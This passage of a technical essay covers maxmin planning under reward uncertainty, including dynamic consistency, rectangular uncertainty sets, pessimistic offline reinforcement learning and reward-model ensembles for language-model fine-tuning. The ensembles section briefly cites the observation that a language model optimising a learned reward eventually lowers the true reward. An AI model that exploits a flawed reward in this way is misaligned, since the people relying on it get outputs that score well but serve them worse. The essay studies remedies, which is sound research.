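An agent that starts in s₁ should always take the first action, because the second could be worth −1. Now let the agent start in either state with equal probability. In s₀ it should take the first action, which is never worse. If it takes the first action in s₁ with probability y, its average return is

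½ [ y + t(1 − 2y) ]

The worst case is t = 0 or t = 1, so the guarantee is ½ min{y, 1 − y}. This is highest at y = ½, where it equals ¼. The second action in s₁ is useful here because it gives a high reward when t is high, which is when the reward in s₀ is low.

An agent that makes this plan and then reaches s₁ is in the same position as one that started there. If it replans, it switches from a coin flip to the first action, which lowers its guarantee, measured before the draw, from ¼ to 0.

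### Why the per-step minimum avoids the problem

An agent that takes the minimum at each step plans with the fixed reward r_min, so it faces an ordinary MDP. Past rewards and unrealised branches don't affect how it ranks its remaining options. In the first example, r_min is 0 at x and y and 4 at z. The agent chooses route B, and if something pushes it onto x, it goes to z, as it would have planned at the start.

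This consistency lowers the guarantee from the start. Route B guarantees 6, while a plan the agent kept to would have guaranteed 10. In Grand-Clément's example, the per-step minimum uses t = 1 in s₀ and t = 0 in s₁. The agent then takes the first action in both states wherever it starts, and its guarantee with a random start is 0 instead of ¼.

*Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves that, for uncertain transition probabilities, only rectangular sets are compatible with dynamic programming in full generality. Dynamic programming works backwards from later states to earlier ones, so the best continuation from a state must be the same for every past. With uncertain rewards, the linear program for the whole-process minimum avoids this requirement by solving for the entire policy at once, but it produces a plan for one starting distribution.

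### Maxmin expected utility and rectangular priors

Economists have argued about the same problem for decades. Gilboa and Schmeidler axiomatized maxmin expected utility in 1989, according to Knox (2003) in *Foundations for Learning How to Invest when Returns are Uncertain*. Under this rule, a decision maker has a set of probability distributions, called priors, and ranks each option by its lowest expected utility over the set.

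The whole-process minimum is a special case of taking the lowest expected return over a set of priors. Here the unknown fact is which reward is true, r₁ or r₂, and the set includes every distribution over the two, combined with the known odds of chance events. As with mixtures of rewards, the lowest expected return over the set is the lower of the returns under r₁ and r₂.

Under the independence axiom of expected utility theory, mixing each of two options with the same third option doesn't change which one a person prefers. Gilboa and Schmeidler keep this axiom only for third options that give the same reward whatever the unknown fact turns out to be. Worst-case preferences can violate the full axiom, as they do at cell x. On its own, z has a better worst case than y, but mixing each half and half with (10, 0) gives (7, 2) for z and (5, 5) for y, which reverses the order. The reward collected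 at x acts as the third option, so an agent that forgets it can reach a different decision from the one it planned.

In *Recursive multiple-priors*, Epstein and Schneider (2003) ask when a maxmin decision maker is dynamically consistent. They assume that the decision maker follows maxmin expected utility at every point in time and that every event is possible. Its preferences are then consistent exactly when its set of priors is rectangular and it updates each prior separately by Bayes' rule. A set of priors is rectangular if any belief in the set about the next piece of news can be combined with any beliefs in the set about what follows it.

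They illustrate a failure with an urn of 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are blue or green in unknown proportions, with a chance of blue between ⅙ and ½. Somebody draws a ball and first announces only whether it is green. The lowest chances of winning two bets are:

| Bet | Before the announcement | If not green | If green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red or green | 1/2 | 2/5 | 1 |
| Blue or green | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 |

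Before the announcement, the decision maker prefers to bet on blue or green, which wins with probability exactly ⅔. Afterwards, it prefers the bet on red or green if the ball isn't green, and is indifferent between the two bets if it is. It therefore knows in advance that it won't prefer its first choice after the announcement, whatever the ball's color.

Replacing the set of priors with its rectangular hull removes the conflict. The lowest chance of winning stays at ½ for red or green but falls to 4/9 for blue or green, so the bet on red or green is now better from the start. However, the probability of red ranges from ⅕ to 5/9 across the priors in the hull, although exactly a third of the balls are red. Similarly, the rectangular hull of r₁ and r₂ includes rewards under which x and y are not worth 10 together.

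The hull also depends on the order in which information arrives. If the announcement revealed whether the ball is red, the original set would already be rectangular, so there would be no need to enlarge it.

### Enlarging the set or keeping to the plan

Epstein and Schneider defend the enlargement by distinguishing the set of probability laws that the decision maker considers possible from the set it uses to rank its options. The second set also reflects how the decision maker reasons backwards from later choices, and the rectangular hull is the smallest enlargement that makes this reasoning work. They concede that consistency is problematic in the urn example, because betting on blue or green beforehand seems sensible. Outside such cases they see no intuitive choice that the hull contradicts, but they say they can't prove there is none.

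In their best examples, beliefs are specified one step at a time, as in a random walk whose chance of going up lies in the same interval at every step. Enlarging the reward set likewise does no harm when the set has a separate interval for each cell, but it can do a lot of harm when the evidence constrains totals.

*Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (Bastianello, Faro and Santos, 2020) describes the enlargement as adding members to a committee. A government consults experts who disagree, for example about how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. It follows them when they are unanimous and otherwise goes by the most pessimistic expert. If the experts expect news, this rule can lead to decisions that the government later regrets. The paper's axioms require adding members whose forecasts combine the opinions of existing ones until the set is rectangular.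 The government could also avoid regret by listening to only one expert, but there seems to be no objective way to pick the best.

Knox instead rejects consequentialism, the assumption that a decision maker should ignore what would have happened in circumstances that did not arise. Consequentialism is attractive in ordinary expected utility theory, but Knox argues that it can be very unattractive when there are many priors. Without consequentialism, the agent at the door of u may still count the 24 it would have earned at v, so it can keep both its original set and its original plan. *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences* develops dynamically consistent updating rules for a family of preferences that includes maxmin expected utility.

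Others see this problem as a reason to doubt the whole approach. In *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) object that the approach leads to behaviour most economists would call irrational, such as sensitivity to irrelevant sunk costs and aversion to information. Both appear in the examples above. An agent that remembers (10, 0) at x lets past reward, which it can no longer change, decide between y and z. An agent that would turn aside at either door does better if it can't see which door it has reached, because going through without knowing averages 12. Route A gives 10, so the agent would give up as much as 2 to avoid seeing which door it has reached.

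Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replies that these effects come from basic trade-offs arising naturally when probabilities are unknown. This seems right, at least for sunk rewards. The reward collected at x matters to a guarantee about the total, and ignoring it reduces the guarantee from 10 to 4.

### Two different adversaries

Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, explain the inconsistency by the timing of the adversary's move. In one example, an agent must predict a quantity that equals 1 with probability ⅔ and 0 otherwise. It will first see a signal, but it knows nothing about how the signal relates to the quantity. Before seeing the signal, the best plan is to ignore it and predict 1, which is wrong a third of the time. After seeing the signal, whatever it is, the agent can no longer rule out any probability that the quantity is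 1, so the maxmin choice becomes a coin flip, which is wrong half the time.

Predicting 1 is right if the adversary picks the distribution before the signal, but flipping a coin is right if the adversary picks it afterwards, because the adversary then also learns from the signal and may use it better than the agent. Grünwald and Halpern conclude that neither answer is inconsistent and that the agent only has to know which game it is playing. They also prove that the two games agree when the set is rectangular, although they also agree for some sets that aren't.

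An agent whose reward was fixed before it set out should generally keep to its plan, because reaching u doesn't change which reward is true. Turning aside at u guards against an adversary who picks the reward after seeing where chance has put the agent. But the agent made its plan using the whole-process minimum, which assumes the adversary has to pick the reward beforehand. If a client decides what counts as success after the draw, the agent should turn aside at u, but it should also have taken route A.

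An agent can keep to its plan without storing an action for every situation. If R is convex, closed and bounded, the maxmin policy is optimal for the least favourable reward r*. An optimal policy for a known reward stays optimal in every state it reaches, so an agent that replans with the original r* has no reason to leave its plan. In the doors example, r* is the equal mixture of r₁ and r₂. The agent values u at 12 and the side cell at 5, so it goes through. Replanning with r* doesn't settle ties, though. In Grand-Clément's example with a random start, r* is t = ½ and both actions in s₁ are worth 0, so the agent has to keep flipping the coin as planned.

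If a designer can't make the agent keep to its plan, for instance because its software always replans, they can at least make it account for its future replanning. Such an agent values the route through x at 4, because it predicts that it will enter z, and takes route B instead. It values route C with the side cells at 5 and takes route A. It gives up some of the guarantee but avoids the worst outcomes of switching.

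Rectangular sets may not work as a remedy when several agents interact. *A Note on Kuhn's Theorem with Ambiguity Averse Players* (2014) uses an example game to show that restricting every player's beliefs to rectangular sets can't ensure dynamic consistency in general. Each player learns things in a different order, and whether a set is rectangular depends on that order.

### Rewards that the agent can see

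So far the agent has learned where it is but never what it earned. Grand-Clément's one-state example, in which r₁ pays 1 only for the first action and r₂ only for the second, shows how much this assumption matters. With its payments hidden, the agent flips a coin at every step and is guaranteed

1 / (2(1 − γ))

If it sees its payments, it needs to flip the coin only once. A payment of 1 means it should repeat the action, and a payment of 0 means it should switch. The first step earns ½ on average and every later step earns 1, so the guarantee rises to

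½ + γ / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9, this is an increase from 5 to 9.5. An agent that knew the reward from the start would get 10.

The gain disappears if R also contains the mixtures of r₁ and r₂. The adversary can then choose the equal mixture, under which both actions pay ½ at every step. The agent sees this payment and recognises the reward, but it has nothing better to do with the knowledge. The guarantees for γ = 0.9 are:

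| Reward set | Payments hidden | Payments visible | Reward known from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| r₁ and r₂ only | 5 | 9.5 | 10 |
| All mixtures of r₁ and r₂ | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The same holds for any closed, bounded and convex set. Even an agent that knew the least favourable reward r* from the start could achieve only the maxmin value, and observing rewards along the way can't help more than knowing r* in advance.

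For an agent that observes its rewards, believing that r₁ and r₂ are equally likely is different from believing that the reward is their average. In the first case, the first reward it receives reveals which action to take for the rest of the run, whereas in the second it has nothing to learn. The designer therefore has to decide whether a mixture of r₁ and r₂ could be the true reward. It usually could when R is a polytope of weights, but not when r₁ and r₂ represent two distinct tasks and the designer meant exactly one of them.

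Learning also depends on the reward staying the same. For transition probabilities that can change over time, Grand-Clément shows that an agent gains nothing from remembering the past if the adversary chooses after seeing the current state, whether or not it also sees the action. The adversary can choose differently at each step, whatever the agent has learned. The per-step minimum treats rewards in the same way, so an agent that uses it would still expect 0 from an action that had just given it a reward of 1.

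In *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Si and colleagues (2025) examine 36 combinations of what the agent and the adversary may remember and how they may act, again with uncertain transitions. Dynamic programming fails in five of them. In all five, the agent can respond to more of the past than the adversary can, so it can experiment and exploit what it learns. For an agent with full memory facing an adversary that must keep to one choice, they propose a policy that explores and then acts on its findings, and prove that it comes close to the best possible as the effective horizon 1/(1−γ) grows. Similarly, in the one-state example with γ = 0.99, seeing the payments raises the guarantee from 50 to 99.5 out of a possible 100.

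### Whether to ask or explore

A robot that is unsure what its designer wanted usually receives no reward signal, so it can only ask, or try something and wait for a correction. Suppose that in the one-state example, with γ = 0.9, asking a question reveals the true reward but lowers the agent's return by c. If only r₁ and r₂ are possible and the agent can't see its rewards, asking guarantees 10 − c instead of 5, so it should ask whenever c is below 5. If it can see its rewards, the answer is worth at most ½. If the mixtures are also possible, asking guarantees 5 − c, so a maxmin agent won't give up any return for a complete answer.

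The answer would still be useful. If r₁ is true, an agent that learns from the first reward it receives gets 9.5, while one that keeps flipping coins gets 5. The learner also does at least as well under every other mixture. But maxmin ranks the two policies equally because it compares them only under the equal mixture, where they tie. A designer could tell the agent to break such ties in favour of learning, but this would not make it ask a question if asking took away even a little reward.

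Minimax regret does distinguish the two policies. When all the mixtures are possible, the coin-flipper's largest regret is 5, because it gets 5 under r₁ or r₂ when 10 was available. The learner's largest regret is ½, all from the first step. If the agent can see its rewards, it would give up as much as ½ in reward for an answer that leaves it with no other regret. One could combine the two rules by using regret to decide which questions to ask a person and maxmin to decide how to act on what remains unknown, which would keep the robot from walking into lava to learn its reward.

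## Worst-case planning with rewards learned from data

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent can neither ask questions nor explore, so it has to plan with existing data. The data are finite and often noisy, so they rarely rule out a reward function for certain, but they can make some rewards much less plausible than others. The consistent reward set R then becomes a confidence set, which contains the true reward for, say, 95% of the datasets that could have been drawn.

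### From comparisons to a confidence set

A preference between two trajectories gives a strict inequality on the reward only if the person never makes mistakes. The Bradley–Terry model allows for mistakes by assuming that a person prefers trajectory A to trajectory B with probability

σ( G(A; r) − G(B; r) ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

If the two returns are equal, the person picks A half the time, and if A's return is much higher, the person almost always picks A. The likelihood of a candidate reward is the probability of the observed answers under that reward. The maximum likelihood estimate is the reward with the highest likelihood. A confidence set contains every reward whose log-likelihood is within some amount ζ of the highest.

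Suppose people prefer A to B in 70% of comparisons. With ζ = 2, which corresponds to roughly 95% confidence when there is one unknown number, the sets are:

| Comparisons | A preferred | Best estimate of A's lead | Leads that stay in R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 0.85 | −0.46 to 2.42 |
| 100 | 70 | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.30 |

After ten comparisons, R still contains rewards under which B is the better trajectory, but after 100 it no longer does. The comparisons provide information only about the difference between A's and B's returns, so the methods below measure returns relative to a reference.

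### Choosing an overestimate

An agent could ignore R and plan with the best estimate. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) explain how this goes wrong in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* Suppose an agent chooses once among several actions and estimates each action's reward by its average in the data. Each estimate is right on average, but the agent picks the action with the highest one, and an action that the data cover poorly can have a high estimate by luck.

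For example, suppose one action has a true reward of 1 and 100 observations, while nine others each have a true reward of 0 and one observation. If each observation has a standard deviation of 1, at least one of the nine bad actions has a higher estimated reward than the good one in about 79% of datasets. Subtracting three standard errors from every estimate lowers the good action's estimate by 0.3 and the others by 3, so the agent picks a bad action in only about one dataset in a thousand.

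The same protection applies to whole policies. Let L(π) be the value of π under any of the three minimums, π* the best policy and π̂ the policy with the highest L. If R contains the true reward r°, L never overestimates any policy, so

J(π̂, r°) ≥ L(π̂) ≥ L(π*)

and therefore

J(π*, r°) − J(π̂, r°) ≤ J(π*, r°) − L(π*)

The agent's loss depends on how much L underestimates the best policy. It doesn't matter how little the data reveal about bad policies.

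All three minimums give this protection, but the least pessimistic one gives the tightest bound. In the earlier example with four paths of 16 cells and an ellipsoid of rewards, the policy's true value is at most 2 above its best guess. If that policy is optimal, the agent loses at most 18 with the minimum taken at each step, 6 with it taken over each trajectory and 4 with it taken over the whole process.

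### Pessimistic maximum likelihood

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) applies this idea to the method companies use to fine-tune language models. People compare responses to the same prompt, a reward model learns from the comparisons, and the language model learns to produce responses that score highly. In the simplest version, the prompt is the state s, the whole response is a single action a, and the reward is linear in known features φ(s,a).

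They first compute the maximum likelihood weights ŵ. R then contains the weights near ŵ, where "near" is strict in directions that the comparisons cover well and loose in the others. The agent picks the policy that maximises

min_w E_s[ w·( φ(s, π(s)) − v ) ]

over w in R, where v is a reference feature vector. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data.

They also construct a case in which planning with ŵ fails however much data the agent has. There are four actions, and the true weights on the two features that matter are −1 and 0.1:

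| Action | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | (1, 1) | −0.9 |
| a₂ | (1, 0) | −1 |
| a₃ | (0, 0) | 0 |
| a₄ | (0, 1) | 0.1 |

All comparisons but one are between a₁ and a₂, which differ only in the second feature. The remaining one is between a₂ and a₃, and with probability 0.27 the person mistakenly prefers a₂. If so, and if there is enough data on the second feature, the maximum likelihood weight on the first feature is positive, which puts a₁ above a₄ and a₂ above a₃. The agent therefore takes a₁ or a₂ and loses at least 1. More comparisons between a₁ and a₂ don't correct the mistake, because they contain no information about the first feature. Zhu and colleagues prove that the average loss is at least 0.1 for every dataset size above one.

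The pessimistic agent avoids this. If R contains the true weights and v is zero, the worst values of a₁ and a₂ are at most −0.9 and −1, while the value of a₃ is exactly 0 under all weights. The agent therefore takes a₃ or a₄, and it takes a₄ once the second weight is estimated precisely enough. In a simulation of this example with 10 to 500 comparisons and 100 repetitions for each size, the pessimistic agent's loss shrank towards zero, while the agent that planned with ŵ alone kept choosing bad actions.

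Pessimistic maximum likelihood is a whole-process minimum, because the adversary picks one w for all prompts. A planner that computed a lower bound at each state would instead maximise

E_s[ min_w w·( φ(s, π(s)) − v ) ]

With only one state, as in the example, the two formulas are the same. With many prompts, the second formula lets the adversary use one set of weights for a question about medicine and another for a question about cooking. The guarantee for the first formula depends on the best policy's features averaged over prompts, so uncertainty that raises the score on some prompts and lowers it on others partly cancels.

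Zhu and colleagues extend the method to comparisons between whole trajectories in an MDP with known transitions. They learn the weights from differences in feature totals, then take the minimum over R of the policy's expected return.

### A penalty at every state or one value function at the start

Much of offline reinforcement learning deals with the reverse situation, in which the data include the reward at every step but the agent doesn't know the transition probabilities. The agent has to estimate a value function, which gives the expected return from each state and action.

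Jin and colleagues handle the uncertainty with a penalty at every state and action. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step. At each step it estimates the reward plus the value of the next state, and then subtracts Γ(s,a), a bound on the error of that estimate:

V̂(s) = maxₐ [ estimate of (reward + next value) − Γ(s,a) ]

The algorithm also clips values to the possible range. The result is a lower bound that holds at every state at once. With high probability, the agent falls short of the best policy by at most twice the total penalty that the best policy collects on average.

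Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, object that pointwise penalties of this kind can be too pessimistic to find good policies. For each policy π, they form the set F_π of value functions that nearly satisfy the Bellman equation on the data:

f(s,a) ≈ r + γ f(s′, π)

where f(s′,π) is the average of f over the actions that π takes in s′. They then solve

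max_π min_f f(s₀, π), with f in F_π

The adversary picks one value function, and only its value at the initial state s₀ counts. That function must be consistent from each state to the next, so it can be low everywhere only if the data allow it.

On Route C, for example, suppose two value functions fit the data. One assigns 24 to u and 0 to v, and the other does the reverse. Their pointwise minimum is 0 at both cells, which makes the value at the start of the route 0, even though each function by itself gives the start a value of 12.

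The sets in this work contain value functions, which combine rewards with whatever the agent believes about transitions, so they aren't reward sets in the earlier sense. F_π also differs from policy to policy, whereas R stays the same. The linear program for the whole-process minimum relies on a fixed R and doesn't carry over. But there is a close connection. For a fixed policy π and the true transitions, every value function f is exactly right for the reward

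r_f(s,a) = f(s,a) − γ E[ f(s′, π) ]

Xie and colleagues use this fact in the proof for their practical algorithm. Picking one value function for a policy is therefore equivalent to picking one reward for the whole process, as long as the planner has a separate reward set for each policy.

The initial-state method's stronger guarantee is easiest to see when value functions are linear in d features. The bound on the loss then scales as d/√n for the pointwise method and √(d/n) for the initial-state method, ignoring logarithms and the length of the horizon. With 100 features, the second bound is ten times smaller for the same amount of data, or equal to the first with a hundredth of the data. This comparison holds when the number of actions is small and finite, and Jin and colleagues note that splitting the sample can improve the dependence on d in their own bound. Both bounds add up the uncertainty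 at each step of the comparison policy's path, so neither reflects the cancellation that makes route C worth 12.

The pointwise method is far easier to run, since it's ordinary value iteration with an extra term. The exact initial-state method has to evaluate every policy separately, so Xie and colleagues give a practical version that alternates between finding a pessimistic value function for the current policy and shifting the policy towards actions with higher values under that function. In general, its error falls only as n^(−1/5), where n is the amount of data, so halving the error takes 32 times as much data instead of four times.

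### Comparing whole trajectories

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, drop the assumption that rewards are linear. Each item in their dataset is a pair of trajectories, one from a distribution μ₀ and one from a distribution μ₁, together with a person's preference. The planner works in three steps:

1. Find the reward function with the highest likelihood in some large class, such as the functions that a neural network can represent.
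2. Let R contain every reward in the class whose log-likelihood is within ζ of the highest.
3. Choose the policy that solves max_π min_r ( J(π, r) − E[ r(τ) ] ), where the trajectory τ comes from a reference distribution.

They recommend μ₁ as the reference. If the data cover the reference well, the method guarantees with high probability that the agent does at least as well as the reference. This coverage is automatic when the reference is also the policy to compete with.

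The minimum is again over the whole process, but the rewards can be more general than those in earlier sections. A person may judge a trajectory by something that isn't a sum over its steps, such as whether an essay has a consistent argument. The occupancy measure then doesn't determine a policy's value, and the best policy may need to remember the past. Zhan and colleagues therefore search over policies with memory. They say this step is computationally hard in general and suggest replacing the restriction to R with a penalty for rewards that fit the data badly.

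The guarantee contains a factor κ, the inverse of the smallest slope of the preference curve. Under the Bradley–Terry model, κ is about 22,000 if returns can differ by 10. The amount of data required by the bound grows with κ². People almost always give the same answer when the gap is that large, so their answers reveal little about its exact size.

### Coverage of steps and coverage of trajectories

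Every guarantee of this kind requires the data to cover the policy that the agent is compared with. One measure of coverage is how many times more often a state and action occur together at a given step under that policy than in the data. Another is the same ratio for complete trajectories.

The ratio for a whole trajectory can be much larger than the ratio for a single step. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) describes an MDP with one state and two actions. The data come from a policy that chooses between the actions by flipping a fair coin at each step, and the target policy always takes the same action. The ratio is only 2 at each step, but over 20 steps the ratio for the whole trajectory is 2²⁰, so the target's trajectory appears about once in a million runs. If the data include the reward of each step, a planner doesn't need that trajectory,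 because it can learn what each action is worth from any run.

Zhan and colleagues prove that this can fail when people compare whole trajectories. For any step ratio limit C above 1 and any horizon of at least two steps, there are problems within that limit in which every learning method has an expected loss of at least a constant times the smaller of C − 1 and 1. This bound doesn't depend on the number of comparisons, so more data can't reduce the loss below it. The bound holds even when the true reward is a sum over steps.

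A small example shows how this can happen. The agent chooses x or x′ and then y or y′. Half the trajectories in the data consist of x and y′, and the other half of x′ and y. The target policy takes x and then y. Each of these steps appears in half of the trajectories, so the step ratio is 2. But if we add 5 to the rewards of x and y and subtract 5 from those of x′ and y′, both observed trajectories keep their returns, while the target's return rises by 10. Comparing trajectories from this dataset therefore cannot reveal the change.

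### When covering every step is enough

A more recent result seems to contradict this. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, prove that coverage of steps is sufficient to learn from feedback on whole trajectories. With one noisy score per trajectory, H steps, a step ratio of C and a target accuracy of ε, their method needs on the order of

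C H⁴ / ε²

trajectories, up to logarithms. They also prove that no method can improve on H⁴. When the data show the reward at every step, the known lower bound is H³/ε². For 20 steps, the difference is a factor of 20. This factor is the price of getting one number per trajectory instead of 20.

The same growth in H holds for preferences, apart from constants that depend on the preference model and the range of possible returns. That range grows with H, so the total growth may be faster for long trajectories.

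The two results make different assumptions:

| | Zhan and colleagues' lower bound | Ren and Xie's guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | Sum over steps | Sum over steps |
| Source of the trajectories | Two distributions, μ₀ and μ₁, which may differ | One policy that looks only at the current state and step |
| Step coverage | Counts only μ₀ | Counts the one policy that produced all the data |
| Value functions | No condition | The planner's class must contain good approximations and stay closed under Bellman updates |

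The second row explains the small example. If x and x′ lead to the same state, a policy that depends only on the current state can't always follow x with y′ and x′ with y. It has to choose between y and y′ without regard to the first step, so all four combinations appear in the data. Comparing x followed by y with x′ followed by y then gives the difference between x and x′. With 20 such choices, the agent has 20 unknown differences to estimate, and it can estimate them from the scores of mixed trajectories without seeing the target's own trajectory.

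Ren and Xie also show that learning can take far more data when a trajectory's reward is not a sum over its steps. If a trajectory scores 1 only when all H steps succeed, learning can require on the order of 2ᴴ trajectories, even with deterministic transitions and a step ratio of at most 2.

Their algorithm learns a reward for each step and a value function together. For the current policy, it looks for a pair that fits the data and gives the policy the smallest advantage over the policy that collected the data. If the value function satisfies the Bellman equation exactly, that advantage is

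J(π, r) − J(π_data, r)

The minimum is therefore over the whole process, and the data-collecting policy serves as the reference.

### What people judge and what the adversary chooses

It's easy to assume that feedback on trajectories calls for a minimum on each trajectory. In these methods, the two are separate decisions:

| Method | Feedback on | Adversary chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | Each step | Separately at each state and action |
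| Xie and colleagues | Each step | One value function per policy |
| Zhu and colleagues, main version | Single responses | One reward per policy |
| Zhan and colleagues | Whole trajectories | One reward per policy |
| Ren and Xie | Whole trajectories | One reward and value function per policy |

None of them takes a separate minimum for each trajectory. The feedback determines which rewards belong to R, but how the agent uses R depends on which minimum it takes. An agent could learn R from comparisons between trajectories and then take the minimum at each step, but it would lose the information about totals in those comparisons, as the per-step planner did with cells x and y.

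Some feedback doesn't fit either unit neatly. For example, a person may compare two actions in a state by asking which leads to the better outcome if the agent acts optimally afterwards. Zhu and colleagues point out that pessimism is hard to add here, because the comparisons give information about each action's value under the best policy, while the planner needs a lower bound for every policy it considers. In this case, Zhan and colleagues have the agent pick the action with the highest estimate, without taking a minimum. Their guarantee relies on the extra assumption that near-ties between the best action and the others are rare.

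### Ensembles of reward models

Overestimated rewards are a large-scale problem in fine-tuning a language model, because the model searches a huge number of possible responses for high scores. Zhu and colleagues cite a 2022 observation by Gao, Schulman and Hilton that the true reward first rises and then falls as the language model optimises a learned reward.

One remedy is to train several reward models on the comparisons and score each response by the lowest of their scores. If the language model writes only one response, that response is both a single step and a complete trajectory, so the per-step and per-trajectory minimums are the same. The whole-process minimum instead uses the same reward model for every prompt, the one with the lowest average score.

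Suppose there are two equally common kinds of prompt, two reward models and two ways to answer:

| Prompt | Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First kind | Detailed | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| First kind | Plain | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Second kind | Detailed | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Second kind | Plain | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If each response is given its lowest score under either model, plain answers are better for both kinds of prompt. If the adversary has to choose one model for all prompts, detailed answers are better, because they average 5 under both models and plain answers average 4. This second result depends on the mix of prompts. If the second kind disappeared, detailed answers would be worth 2 in the worst case and the planner would switch to plain ones, although nothing about the first kind had changed. When each response is given its lowest score, the best answer to one kind of prompt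 doesn't depend on how common the other kind is.

A program that takes the minimum over the average scores in each training batch falls somewhere in between. With batches that draw prompts at random, it assigns these values:

| Prompts per batch | Detailed answers | Plain answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 4 |
| 4 | 3.9 | 4 |
| 8 | 4.2 | 4 |
| All prompts | 5 | 4 |

The batch size, which engineers normally choose for speed and stability, would then decide which answers the language model learns to give.

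The right minimum for an ensemble of reward models depends on why their scores differ. They may differ because of something general, such as how much length matters. If the true reward weights length the same way on every prompt, it is reasonable to use the whole-process minimum, which fixes one model for all prompts. A model that scores long answers 2 points lower on every prompt also lowers their average score by 2, so this minimum still fully accounts for the difference.

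The models may instead make unrelated errors on each response. If five models have independent errors of the same size, the lowest score for a response is on average 1.16 standard deviations below their mean. Over 1,000 prompts, the lowest of the five average scores is only about 0.04 standard deviations below, so the whole-process minimum is barely more cautious than averaging the models. For instance, suppose two models score one answer 20 and 0 and another answer 9 and 9, and the two models' scores are swapped on a second, equally common kind of prompt. A planner that judges a plan by its worst single model over the whole process prefers the answers with split scores, because they average 10 under both models, even though half of the high scores may be errors.

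As with the Lavaland robot's small sample of rewards, taking the lowest score for each response covers combinations of errors that the five models miss, but it also adds combinations that can't be true when the models' disagreement is general. Neither minimum helps with errors that all the models share, because the true reward is then outside the ensemble.

If people compare only answers to the same prompt, each reward model's scores can also include an arbitrary constant for each prompt. Subtracting the model's score for a reference answer to that prompt removes the constant. With the plain answer as the reference, the detailed one scores −2 in the worst case for each kind of prompt, but averages +1 across prompts under either model.

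Pessimistic maximum likelihood may not be directly usable with a neural network. Zhu and colleagues point to a common substitute, a fine-tuning penalty that keeps the language model close to its original version and so within the responses that the data cover. Their analysis gives a theoretical reason for such a penalty. But a penalty based only on distance treats two equally large changes alike, even if the reward models agree about one and disagree about the other.
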